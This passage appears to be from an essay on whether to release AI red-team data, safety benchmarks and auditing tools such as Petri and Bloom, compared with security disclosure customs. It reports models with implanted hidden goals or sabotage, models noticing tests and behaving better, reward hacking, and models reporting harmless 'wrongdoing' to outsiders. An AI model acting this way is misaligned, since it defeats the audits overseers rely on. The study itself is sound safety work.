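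Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something bad. The assistant gave two replies at every turn, and the worker picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. Some assistants were plain language models, while others had safety training or filtering.

Anthropic put the red-team conversations on GitHub in August 2022, along with the ratings and an automated harmlessness score for each. Ganguli and colleagues report collecting and releasing 38,961 conversations, but they also removed any that a filter flagged for possible personal data, so the public set may be slightly smaller. They kept the harmlessness classifier private without saying why.

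An appendix to the paper lists arguments for and against releasing the data. The arguments for release include that the data could help others build harm detectors, study attacks and automate red-teaming. Few groups could afford to collect it themselves, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000 and the full cost was at least ten times that. A public set of about 5,000 similar conversations, which researchers already found useful, also provided a precedent. Ganguli and colleagues wanted sharing such findings to become normal.

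The main argument against release was that someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model. Attackers might also learn about weaknesses in deployed systems, the filter might have missed some personal data, and the conversations could upset people who read them. Another concern was bad publicity, because critics could quote the worst replies as proof that Anthropic's models were unsafe. That would harm the company rather than the public, which helps explain why Ganguli and colleagues thought most organisations had strong incentives to keep their red-team results private.

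They decided that the benefits of releasing the data outweighed the harms, after reading a sample of it and consulting academics and people at three other companies. But they called this a subjective judgement made "in a vacuum", and asked for a neutral forum where developers could discuss such decisions. They also mentioned GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained on offensive forum posts earlier that year. It showed that the danger was real, but also that people could already build a harmful model from public data, which reduces the harm that one more dataset can add.

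Anthropic released a far more capable system in August 2026 without a comparable list, even though a research harness has more uses than a set of old conversations.

### HarmBench and AgentHarm

Two benchmarks from 2024 disclosed a smaller amount of harmful material than the 2022 data, which included the models' harmful replies. The benchmarks are mainly collections of requests, with software to judge how a model responds.

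Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) published *HarmBench*, a set of 510 harmful requests with code for running them and a classifier that detects successful attacks. Their aim was to make research on attacks and defences comparable. Earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups, and changing only the length of the model's reply could shift the measured success rate by up to 30%. They released the classifier because a commercial model used for scoring can change without warning or disappear within a year, making the scores impossible to reproduce.

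Many HarmBench requests come with background text, so a search engine can't easily answer them. One author searched Google for answers to sampled requests and found them for 55% and 50% of those from two older datasets, but for none of the HarmBench requests with background text. The background text makes the test more realistic, but it could itself be dangerous. Mazeika and colleagues say they trimmed anything that might help a malicious reader. To test whether models reproduce copyrighted text, they published only hashes, codes that can confirm a match but can't be turned back into the text.

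*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, contains harmful tasks, such as committing fraud by email, for AI agents that use tools. It has 110 basic tasks, each in four versions, or 440 in total. The tools are simulated, so an agent can "send" an email without anything leaving the computer. This makes the test safe to run and less useful for training an agent to do real damage. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still use the benchmark to optimise a harmful agent, as with any measure of harmfulness.

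Of the 440 tasks, 132 were withheld to keep a set that no developer could have trained on, not because those tasks were more dangerous.

| Release | Published | Withheld | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversations | Transcripts, ratings and harmlessness scores | Possible personal data; the harmlessness classifier | Privacy; none given for the classifier |
| HarmBench | 510 requests, code and classifier | Risky details in the background text; copyrighted passages | Misuse; copyright |
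| AgentHarm | 308 tasks with simulated tools and grading rules | 132 tasks | To keep them out of training data |

The clearest example of HarmBench making a model safer comes from its creators, Mazeika and colleagues, who trained a small model against a continually updated set of automated attacks. The strongest of these attacks then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike those used in training. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench for work like this, which improves attacks and defences together.

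HarmBench also allowed a check on one of the 2022 findings. Ganguli and colleagues had found that larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues tested new requests on new models and failed to replicate this result, finding no link between size and robustness within any of six model families.

There is little evidence of wider use. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites both the 2022 paper and HarmBench, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites AgentHarm, but a citation doesn't show that anyone ran the tests or trained on the data. Nobody appears to have tallied what people did with any of the three datasets, so the 2022 prediction that release would do more good than harm remains untested.

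### The auditing agents of 2025

People wrote the attacks in the 2022 dataset and the tasks in AgentHarm by hand. In 2025, Anthropic described three agents that automate much of this work. It tested them on models in which researchers had implanted a fault, so it knew the right answers.

- The investigator looks for a hidden goal in a model that researchers trained to keep it secret. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.
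- The evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it.
- The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours.

Ten behaviours are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of faults, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Implanted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The result of 7 out of 10 also includes human help, because a person has to review the many possibly worrying transcripts the agent produces.

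In a later experiment, Anthropic tested its audit on three models that researchers had made into saboteurs. The automated auditor identified one of them on its own. A human auditor who also read some of the transcripts caught the other two. Someone who downloads an auditing agent and looks only at its scores should therefore expect to miss some problems.

Anthropic released these agents in part, publishing an open-source replication of the evaluation agent, the prompts for the other two, and sample transcripts of the investigator. The transcripts show how an agent reached its conclusion, which the descriptions of the 2026 releases do not.

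### Petri and Bloom

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, lets anyone with access to the models run automated audits. A researcher writes a "seed", a short plain-English description of a situation to test. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates whatever else the situation needs, such as a company, its emails and the results of the target model's actions. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and picks out the worst cases for a person to read.

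The first release came with 111 seeds and results for 14 models. In some scenarios, the target model worked for a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A fixed list of questions might have missed this behaviour, because someone would have had to think of it first.

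Bloom, released that December, measures how often a known behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. One agent reads a description of the behaviour and works out what to measure.
2. A second invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. A third acts out each scenario with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour.

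Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models in only a few days. They also checked Bloom on ten models instructed to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine from the ordinary versions. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the ordinary model did this just as much.

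Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Others have adapted the code, as in *A multi agent extension for Petri*. These examples are much better evidence of use than citations are, and better than the evidence that people use either of Anthropic's automated research pipelines.

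Anthropic said it released Petri because no single organisation could test for every way AI might fail. It expected users to improve the scoring and write their own seeds. Anthropic offered Bloom as a way to replace tests faster than they go out of date. Neither announcement discusses whether someone could use these tools to find weaknesses to exploit.

In May 2026, Anthropic transferred its AI testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in evaluating AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that people would see its results as neutral.

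They had some reason for doubt. In the launch results, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Claude models also did best overall on Bloom's four tests, which used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that a judge built on the same model as the target may share its biases.

A new owner decides which seeds and scoring rules come with the tool but doesn't remove that bias, since the judge can still be a Claude model. Using judges from several companies is a more direct remedy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested a newer set of models with two auditor models and three judge models, drawn from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out best and scored about the same. Claude's good results therefore don't depend entirely on Claude judging itself, though models from different companies can make the same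 mistakes.

### What happens to a test after publication

A developer can train on a public test deliberately, or by accident when its training data includes web pages that contain the test. Mazeika and colleagues forbid anyone to tune an attack or defence on HarmBench's 410 test requests, or on requests that mean the same thing, and provide another 100 for tuning, but compliance is voluntary. AgentHarm's files contain a canary string, distinctive text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training data. This protects against accidental training only if developers look for the string.

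A developer wants a low score, which a model gets by refusing the harmful tasks. Teaching a model to refuse 264 known requests is easy, and shows little about how it would respond to new ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that memorising the public tasks would not help much, because a high score requires an agent to carry out several steps correctly. This is a good argument, but it applies only to an agent that tries to complete the tasks.

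AgentHarm's 132 private tasks should help reveal whether a model was trained on the public ones, since such a model would refuse the public tasks more often than the private ones. The comparison is not very sensitive, though, because the private tasks are four versions each of only 33 basic tasks, and the 264 tasks in the public test come from 66. For a model that refuses about 80% of requests, chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 percentage points if every version were independent, or about 17 if all versions of a task got the same response. In the original results, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of the public tasks and 67% of the private ones, before anyone could have trained on the benchmark. A similar gap in a new model would therefore be weak evidence of contamination.

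Keeping tasks private also limits which models anyone can test, because sending a task to a company's model over the internet gives the company a copy. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore ran the private tasks on a separate deployment that did not share them with the models' developers, and they plan to use these tasks only on models that can run without giving the developer a copy.

A model may recognise that it is being tested, and behave better than it would in ordinary use, even if the test tasks are kept private. Anthropic tried two remedies in Petri 2.0. A classifier checked each message from the auditor and sent implausible ones back for rewriting, and people rewrote the seeds to add realistic detail. Together these reduced the rate at which Claude models showed signs of knowing about the test by a median of 47%, compared with 37% for the classifier alone and 22% for the new seeds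 alone.

Those figures cover only cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test, and a model could notice without mentioning it. Researchers had also changed the tests to make opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models then missed them altogether. A lower score for taking drastic action without being asked could therefore mean either that the model behaved well or that it missed the opportunity.

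Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made audits more realistic by supplying the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on built with the UK AI Security Institute, runs the target model in the same software it uses with real users.

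What outsiders can test with public auditing tools still depends on what companies disclose. Anyone can download Petri and Dish, but a company's internal prompts, tools and code are usually private. Outsiders can run realistic tests of a coding product that is on sale, but not of an agent that a company uses only for its own research, unless the company gives them access.

### Fixed datasets and generators

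Petri and Bloom also partly avoid contamination by generating new scenarios on every run, so a model gains less from memorising conversations from earlier audits. The protection is incomplete because the seeds are public and developers can still optimise against the tool itself, as the August agents did when they used Petri to score their work on Claude Opus 4.8.

New scenarios make results harder to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that Petri by default invents a different environment each time, so two runs of the same scenario may not test the same thing. Bloom's results were fairly stable over repeated runs, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to report the full configuration with any score. Bloom can also produce a fixed set of single questions, which makes results exactly comparable again, but like any fixed set, it will go out of date if someone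 publishes it.

Unlike a fixed dataset, a generator can improve as models do. The 38,961 conversations from 2022 record what crowdworkers could get out of the models of that time. Petri's user chooses which model acts as the auditor, and a more capable model can write more convincing scenarios and notice more in the replies. More computing power can also help. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that having the auditor repeatedly criticise and revise its messages made audits more realistic, and that further rounds brought further gains.

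But a newer model is not always a better auditor. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlated at 0.75. In the scenarios for one odd behaviour, the odd model and the ordinary one scored about one point apart when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, and about six points apart when Opus 4.1 did. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made, which probably gave those two an advantage as judges. Testing whether each new auditor finds more than seven of the ten implanted behaviours from 2025 would measure progress directly.

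Improving an auditing tool changes what its scores mean. Suppose an old auditor elicits sycophancy from an old model in 20% of conversations, and a new auditor gets the same 20% from a new model. The new model may well be less sycophantic, since its test was harder. To find out, someone has to run the new auditor on the old model, which is possible only while the old model is available.

The same difference affects the decision to release an automated research pipeline. Ganguli and colleagues could read a sample of their data and judge what harm it might do, because the data would not change. A harness that works with any agent will become more powerful, for safety research and for other uses, each time someone connects a better model to it, and its developer cannot take it back after release. Testing the harness with today's best agent therefore gives only a lower bound on what people will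 eventually be able to do with it.

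## How security researchers disclose flaws and release tools

Security researchers began publishing things they could not take back long before AI developers did. News of a flaw in a popular program reaches defenders and attackers at the same time, and so does a tool that finds such flaws automatically. Researchers have well-established customs for disclosing flaws but less experience with releasing automated tools, which are more like a pipeline that automates alignment research.

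### From private report to publication

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public after a fix or a deadline. A typical case has four steps:

1. The finder sends a private technical report to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real.
3. The vendor writes a fix (a patch) and makes it available to users.
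4. The finder publishes the details, either some time after the patch or when a deadline passes without one.

If the vendor doesn't reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then contact the vendor. They count 45 days from their first attempt to contact the vendor, even if it doesn't reply. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, they then publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. They may choose an earlier or later date if attackers are already using the flaw, if it is unusually serious or trivial, or if fixing it means changing an established standard.

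Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own, allows 90 days for a patch and usually another 30 for users to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, as it stood in June 2026, works out like this:

| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
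| Gets a 14-day extension and releases a patch on day 97 | Day 120 |
| Releases no patch | Day 90 |
| Patches a flaw that attackers already use, on day 5 | Day 35 |
| Releases no patch for a flaw that attackers already use | Day 7 |

In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it publicly announces a flaw report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025).

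### Why there is a deadline

The 45-day and 90-day rules are compromises in an old dispute. Supporters of full disclosure want to publish a flaw immediately, so that users know about the danger and vendors cannot ignore it. Their opponents want the vendor to decide when to publish, because details released before a patch expose users to attack.

For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers reported flaws privately and waited for vendors to fix them before publishing. Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Waiting is risky because attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws.

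When CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day rule, some critics thought it was still too slow. Government Technology quoted the security expert Alan Paller, who objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days" but recognised that no policy would please both sides.

Project Zero's record suggests that vendors can meet a deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. The other 60, about 3%, became public without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often. These are Google's own figures, and there is no comparison group of vendors without deadlines, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

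Google argues that publishing the 3% of flaws that were still unpatched did little harm, for three reasons. An attack usually needs several flaws, and Project Zero typically reveals only one. Attackers skilled enough to supply the others could probably have succeeded without Project Zero's help. And a patch normally arrives soon after a missed deadline.

Google made exceptions for 10 of the 2,103 flaws it had counted. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers.

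### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic followed a similar procedure in 2026 for a flaw that its own AI had found in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's ten designers wanted it to remain secure even against quantum computers, and had entered it in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, where it reached the third round in May 2026.

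To forge HAWK signatures, an attacker has to recover a secret from a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry in this lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, found such a symmetry in HAWK, which van Gent and Pulles had not done.

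Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the work at about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in model fees. The person supervising the agents knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mainly gave project-management advice. The Hacker News (2026) reports the effect on the estimated cost of recovering a key:

| Version | Cost before | Cost after |
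|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The last two rows count logic gates, so they are not directly comparable with the first. Anthropic describes the attack on HAWK as "effectively cutting its key strength in half". The attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem, but the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%. Because each drop of one in the exponent halves the work, the attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-512 by a factor of about four trillion, though breaking it still required far more computation than anyone could carry out in practice.

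Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also consulted academics and gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, which it does not name. On 28 July, it announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list and published a paper with working code. The code attacks only HAWK-256 and should take just under four hours on a 96-core server. It signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with NIST's reference software, so a sceptic can test the result without following the mathematics.

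The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptography audits, puts the interval at about 17 hours, but points out that the designers had weeks to check the attack beforehand. Anthropic told them in June, which gave them between four and eight weeks, depending on the day. That is close to CERT/CC's 45 days. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have repaired it, but would also have made it too inefficient to compete.

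### Why this was an easy case

Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so publishing the attack put no users at risk. The contest existed to invite attacks, and HAWK's designers could resolve the problem themselves by withdrawing it. Secrecy would only have led NIST and other cryptographers to keep spending time on a weakened scheme.

A similar attack on a signature scheme in everyday use would be much harder to handle. Every company that had built the scheme into its products would have to replace it, and some devices might never get an update. CERT/CC's exception for established standards allows a different disclosure date in such cases but doesn't specify one. Anthropic raises the same problem and says academia, government and industry need to work out an answer.

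Waiting would also have had limited value, because other people were close to the same result. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes HAWK co-designer Léo Ducas, who says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, and Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted a separate analysis, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), on 30 July.

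Those results came after Anthropic's announcement, so they are weak evidence that someone else would have found the attack anyway. Qtonic Quantum describes better evidence from the NIST mailing list. A researcher had used GPT-5.6 to develop a weaker attack by a different mathematical route, and the draft was dated 17 July, when Anthropic's attack was still private.

HAWK also provides an example of immediate publication. On 25 June, four cryptographers posted what they thought might be a much more devastating attack, but said they had not tested its assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending about 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If the claim were right, doubling the problem size should have increased the number of attempts about eightfold, but a closely related quantity grew about 360-fold. Saarinen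 published the objection on 5 July, and it held up. Full disclosure worked well here because the scheme was not deployed and outsiders could test the claim with little effort.

Some findings take longer to check. In the same July announcement, Anthropic described an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can run the attack in full, because it would require about 2^105 chosen messages. The model developed the idea in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A vendor that received many such reports could reach a 90-day deadline before it knew which ones were valid.

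Anthropic published a record of the model's reasoning from when the model found the main idea for the AES attack. It does not appear to have published a similar record for either alignment pipeline.

### DARPA's contest for automated bug-finders

With HAWK, Anthropic published a flaw but not the model that found it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, required the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their systems for finding flaws.

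The contest ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of its design and results, explains that teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in the programs so they could score the results, but the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted.

In the final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA says they found 86%, which matches the total of 63 challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 known flaws, which would make the share 77%. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them, all for Java programs.

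DARPA's best-known cost figure, about $152 per task, is an average per successful result, not per flaw. A result could be a proof that a flaw exists or a patch, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different planted flaws, not counting the cost of building the systems. This is still within the range that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

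CyberScoop reports that four systems became public on the day of the results, and DARPA later confirmed that all seven were available. The top three teams shared $8.5 million. The organisers paid for adoption as well as publication, setting aside another $1.4 million for competitors who could show their technology was in use in critical infrastructure.

There is fairly good evidence that defenders went on to use the tools. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, counts 27 confirmed real flaws from the competition, in projects including the widely used download program cURL. One of the tools, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects. OpenSSF has set up a group to maintain the tools, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they cost far less to run than Claude Mythos.

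The tools were open, but the flaws they found were not public at first. Two specialist organisations, OSTIF and Ada Logics, verified the findings and reported them privately to maintainers. The developer of an alignment harness could likewise publish the software but withhold a result that would help someone attack a deployed model.

These accounts describe only defenders. An attacker who used one of the systems would have no reason to announce it, so the lack of reported misuse is not strong evidence that none occurred.

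### How strong is the evidence on HexStrike AI?

HexStrike AI is an open-source framework that connects models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security tools. Security testers can use it to look for weaknesses in systems they have permission to attack. Its developers say they built it for defenders.

In September 2025, SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) opened by reporting that criminals had used HexStrike to attack newly revealed flaws in Citrix networking products. The article cited the security company Check Point, and the evidence it later described was discussion on criminal forums. Check Point referred to "dark web chatter" and attributed to the attackers the most striking claim, that HexStrike cut the time for an attack from days to under ten minutes. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *New AI-powered HexStrike tool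 is being used to target multiple Citrix security* noted that such chatter was not enough evidence of abuse.

Attackers were already exploiting the most serious of the Citrix flaws when it became public on 26 August, so the HexStrike framework didn't create that threat, even if some of them later tried it. People who sell or boast about attacks also have reason to exaggerate how fast the attacks are.

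Better evidence came in 2026 from Google, which can see how people use its Gemini models. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that APT31, a hacking group based in China, had posed as a security researcher and tried out HexStrike with Gemini. APT31 asked Gemini to analyse the results of tests against specific US targets, and Google disabled its accounts. In May, Google described a suspected China-linked attacker who deployed HexStrike and another public framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike helped the attacker's agent choose between tools for mapping the targets' systems.

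This is good evidence of real misuse, but Google does not report whether either operation led to a break-in or what the attackers would have done without HexStrike. Skilled groups already had the individual tools and could probably have connected a model to them on their own. The September reports are therefore poor evidence that the release caused harm. Google's reports do show that capable attackers will at least try a free framework within months of its release.

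The same uncertainty applies to the benefits of DARPA's release, since some of those flaws might have come to light anyway. But the benefits are easier to count than the harms, because a maintainer can confirm a flaw and patch it, whereas victims may never learn which tool an attacker used. The same will probably be true for a developer that publishes an alignment harness, so it should not treat a lack of reported misuse as proof of safety.

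### Where the comparison with alignment fails

The comparison with security research works best when an automated researcher finds a fault in one company's product, such as a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The company can fix it by changing a filter or retraining the model, and users will get the new version automatically. The finder can report the fault privately and give the company a deadline to fix it before publishing, as security researchers usually do.

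A weakness in a training method can't be patched the way software can. If an automated researcher discovered that a popular way of training models to be honest teaches them to lie only when nobody is likely to check, every developer that had used the method would have to retrain its models, possibly without knowing of a better method. For an open model, people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the faulty version forever.

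The finder might not know whom to tell, because companies keep much of their production training private. A coordinator could send a confidential warning to many developers and ask each to check its own training. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues asked for a similar neutral forum, though for decisions about red-team data. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute might be able to act as the coordinator.

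Confidential warnings to a large group have drawbacks. Project Zero generally refuses to share reports beyond the vendor, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A warning sent only to leading AI companies would miss smaller developers, universities and most people who retrain open models. These groups would learn about the problem only on publication, which is a reason to keep the private period short.

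The rules for publishing an unfixed flaw also work poorly for AI models. Project Zero can argue that its reports are hard to turn into attacks and that a patch usually follows soon. A training recipe that removes a model's safeguards might work without further development, perhaps after half an hour on one chip, and no patch could reach the copies of open models already in circulation. A deadline would force publication without giving anyone a realistic chance to fix the problem first, so the developer has to decide how much detail, if any, to publish.

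Many alignment findings, however, would give an attacker little to use. If a method is found not to make models honest, the main consequence is that developers should stop relying on it. If no deployed model depends on the method, the case resembles HAWK and the finder can publish immediately. If companies use it, they could train more models with the same fault during a long delay. The main reason for a short private period would be to let them check their deployed models and add temporary protections.

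Applied to the findings of an automated researcher, the security customs would suggest something like this:

| Finding | Who hears first | What starts the clock | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in one company's model | That company | The private report | The finder publishes after a fix or a deadline |
| A way for agents to cheat in a public harness | The harness's maintainers | The private report | The maintainers release a correction and warn users |
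| A widely used training method that fails | A coordinator, which alerts developers | A demonstration that the coordinator can run | The finder publishes, even without a replacement |
| A recipe for removing safeguards from open models | Researchers working on safeguards that survive retraining | Nothing, if no fix is possible | The finder publishes the risk and may withhold the recipe |

Counting the disclosure period from a working demonstration, instead of from the first email, would keep large numbers of AI-written reports from using up everyone's time. Similarly, according to Qtonic Quantum, participants in the NIST discussion of HAWK asked for a machine-checkable proof or a working attack on a smaller target. For alignment, the smaller target could be an open model that the coordinator can retrain in an afternoon. A weakness that appears only in very large models would have to be demonstrated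 another way, such as through a test by a company that already has such a model.

How long the deadline should be is much less clear. Ninety days is reasonable for writing a patch, but a developer may need longer to train and test a new model. Meanwhile, HAWK suggests that several groups using AI can approach the same result within weeks. Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days when attackers are using a flaw. An equivalent rule for alignment could shorten the deadline when the fault appears in a deployed model or a second group reports it.

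None of this settles whether to publish a harness, because a harness is not a flaw that can be fixed. DARPA's contest is a better guide, but it had an advantage that alignment research lacks: each flaw a defender patches is one fewer for an attacker with the same tool. As Saarinen puts it, "AI can't find bugs that aren't there", so an open bug-finder becomes less useful for attacking software that its maintainers have already checked. A safety group that uses a research harness to reduce sycophancy does nothing to stop a capabilities group from using the same harness to raise a mathematics score.

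## Gated access and whether withheld code can be rebuilt

A developer worried that a research harness could be misused can give it only to approved users instead of publishing it. This helps only if people who are refused access can't easily get an equivalent harness another way. Coding agents can now rebuild some software from a written description, so withholding the code may protect very little if the developer also publishes a detailed paper.

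The problem is older than coding agents. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had recreated the withheld training data, trained their own full-size version from OpenAI's description, and released it.

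### How a gate works

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company expanded in October 2026, is a detailed example of gated access. It gives security professionals access to Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking-related requests.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
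| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations supply a business registration number, and those that want Red Team Access also need evidence of competence, such as testers' professional certificates. Every tier bans certain uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Anthropic normally retains members' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation.

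Most of these controls work because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners operate, but a harness is a set of files. Once approved users have a copy, the developer can't see what they do with it, and withdrawing their access achieves nothing. To keep control, the developer would have to host the harness. Outsiders would submit a fault and some tests, and get back a training recipe. Anthropic already allows something similar in security work, a "managed service" in which a firm's staff run the model and the client receives only finished results. But a developer that hosted a harness would see the outsiders' tests, which would make them a less reliable check on its own models.

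Vetting applicants would also be harder than in computer security. A penetration tester can show that a system's owner authorised an attack, but nobody needs permission to retrain a small open model, and alignment research has no established professional certificate. A host could check its logs for users who had replaced the safety tests with mathematics tests, but it could not tell from them whether someone searching for a fix to reward hacking wanted it to sell a better coding agent.

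### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan a general release because it had not yet developed safeguards to block the most dangerous output. Instead, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

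In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. They included power, water and healthcare organisations, and they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

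The partners mainly searched their own software. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91% were real flaws and that 62% were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which 75 (14%) had patches.

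That share is low partly because many maintainers were still early in their 90-day disclosure period. But some had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. The restricted period therefore seems to have helped large partners, who could fix their own code, more than volunteer maintainers. CyberScoop quotes a joint report by three security organisations that said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. A head start for approved alignment researchers would have the same limit if they could find faults much faster than developers could retrain models.

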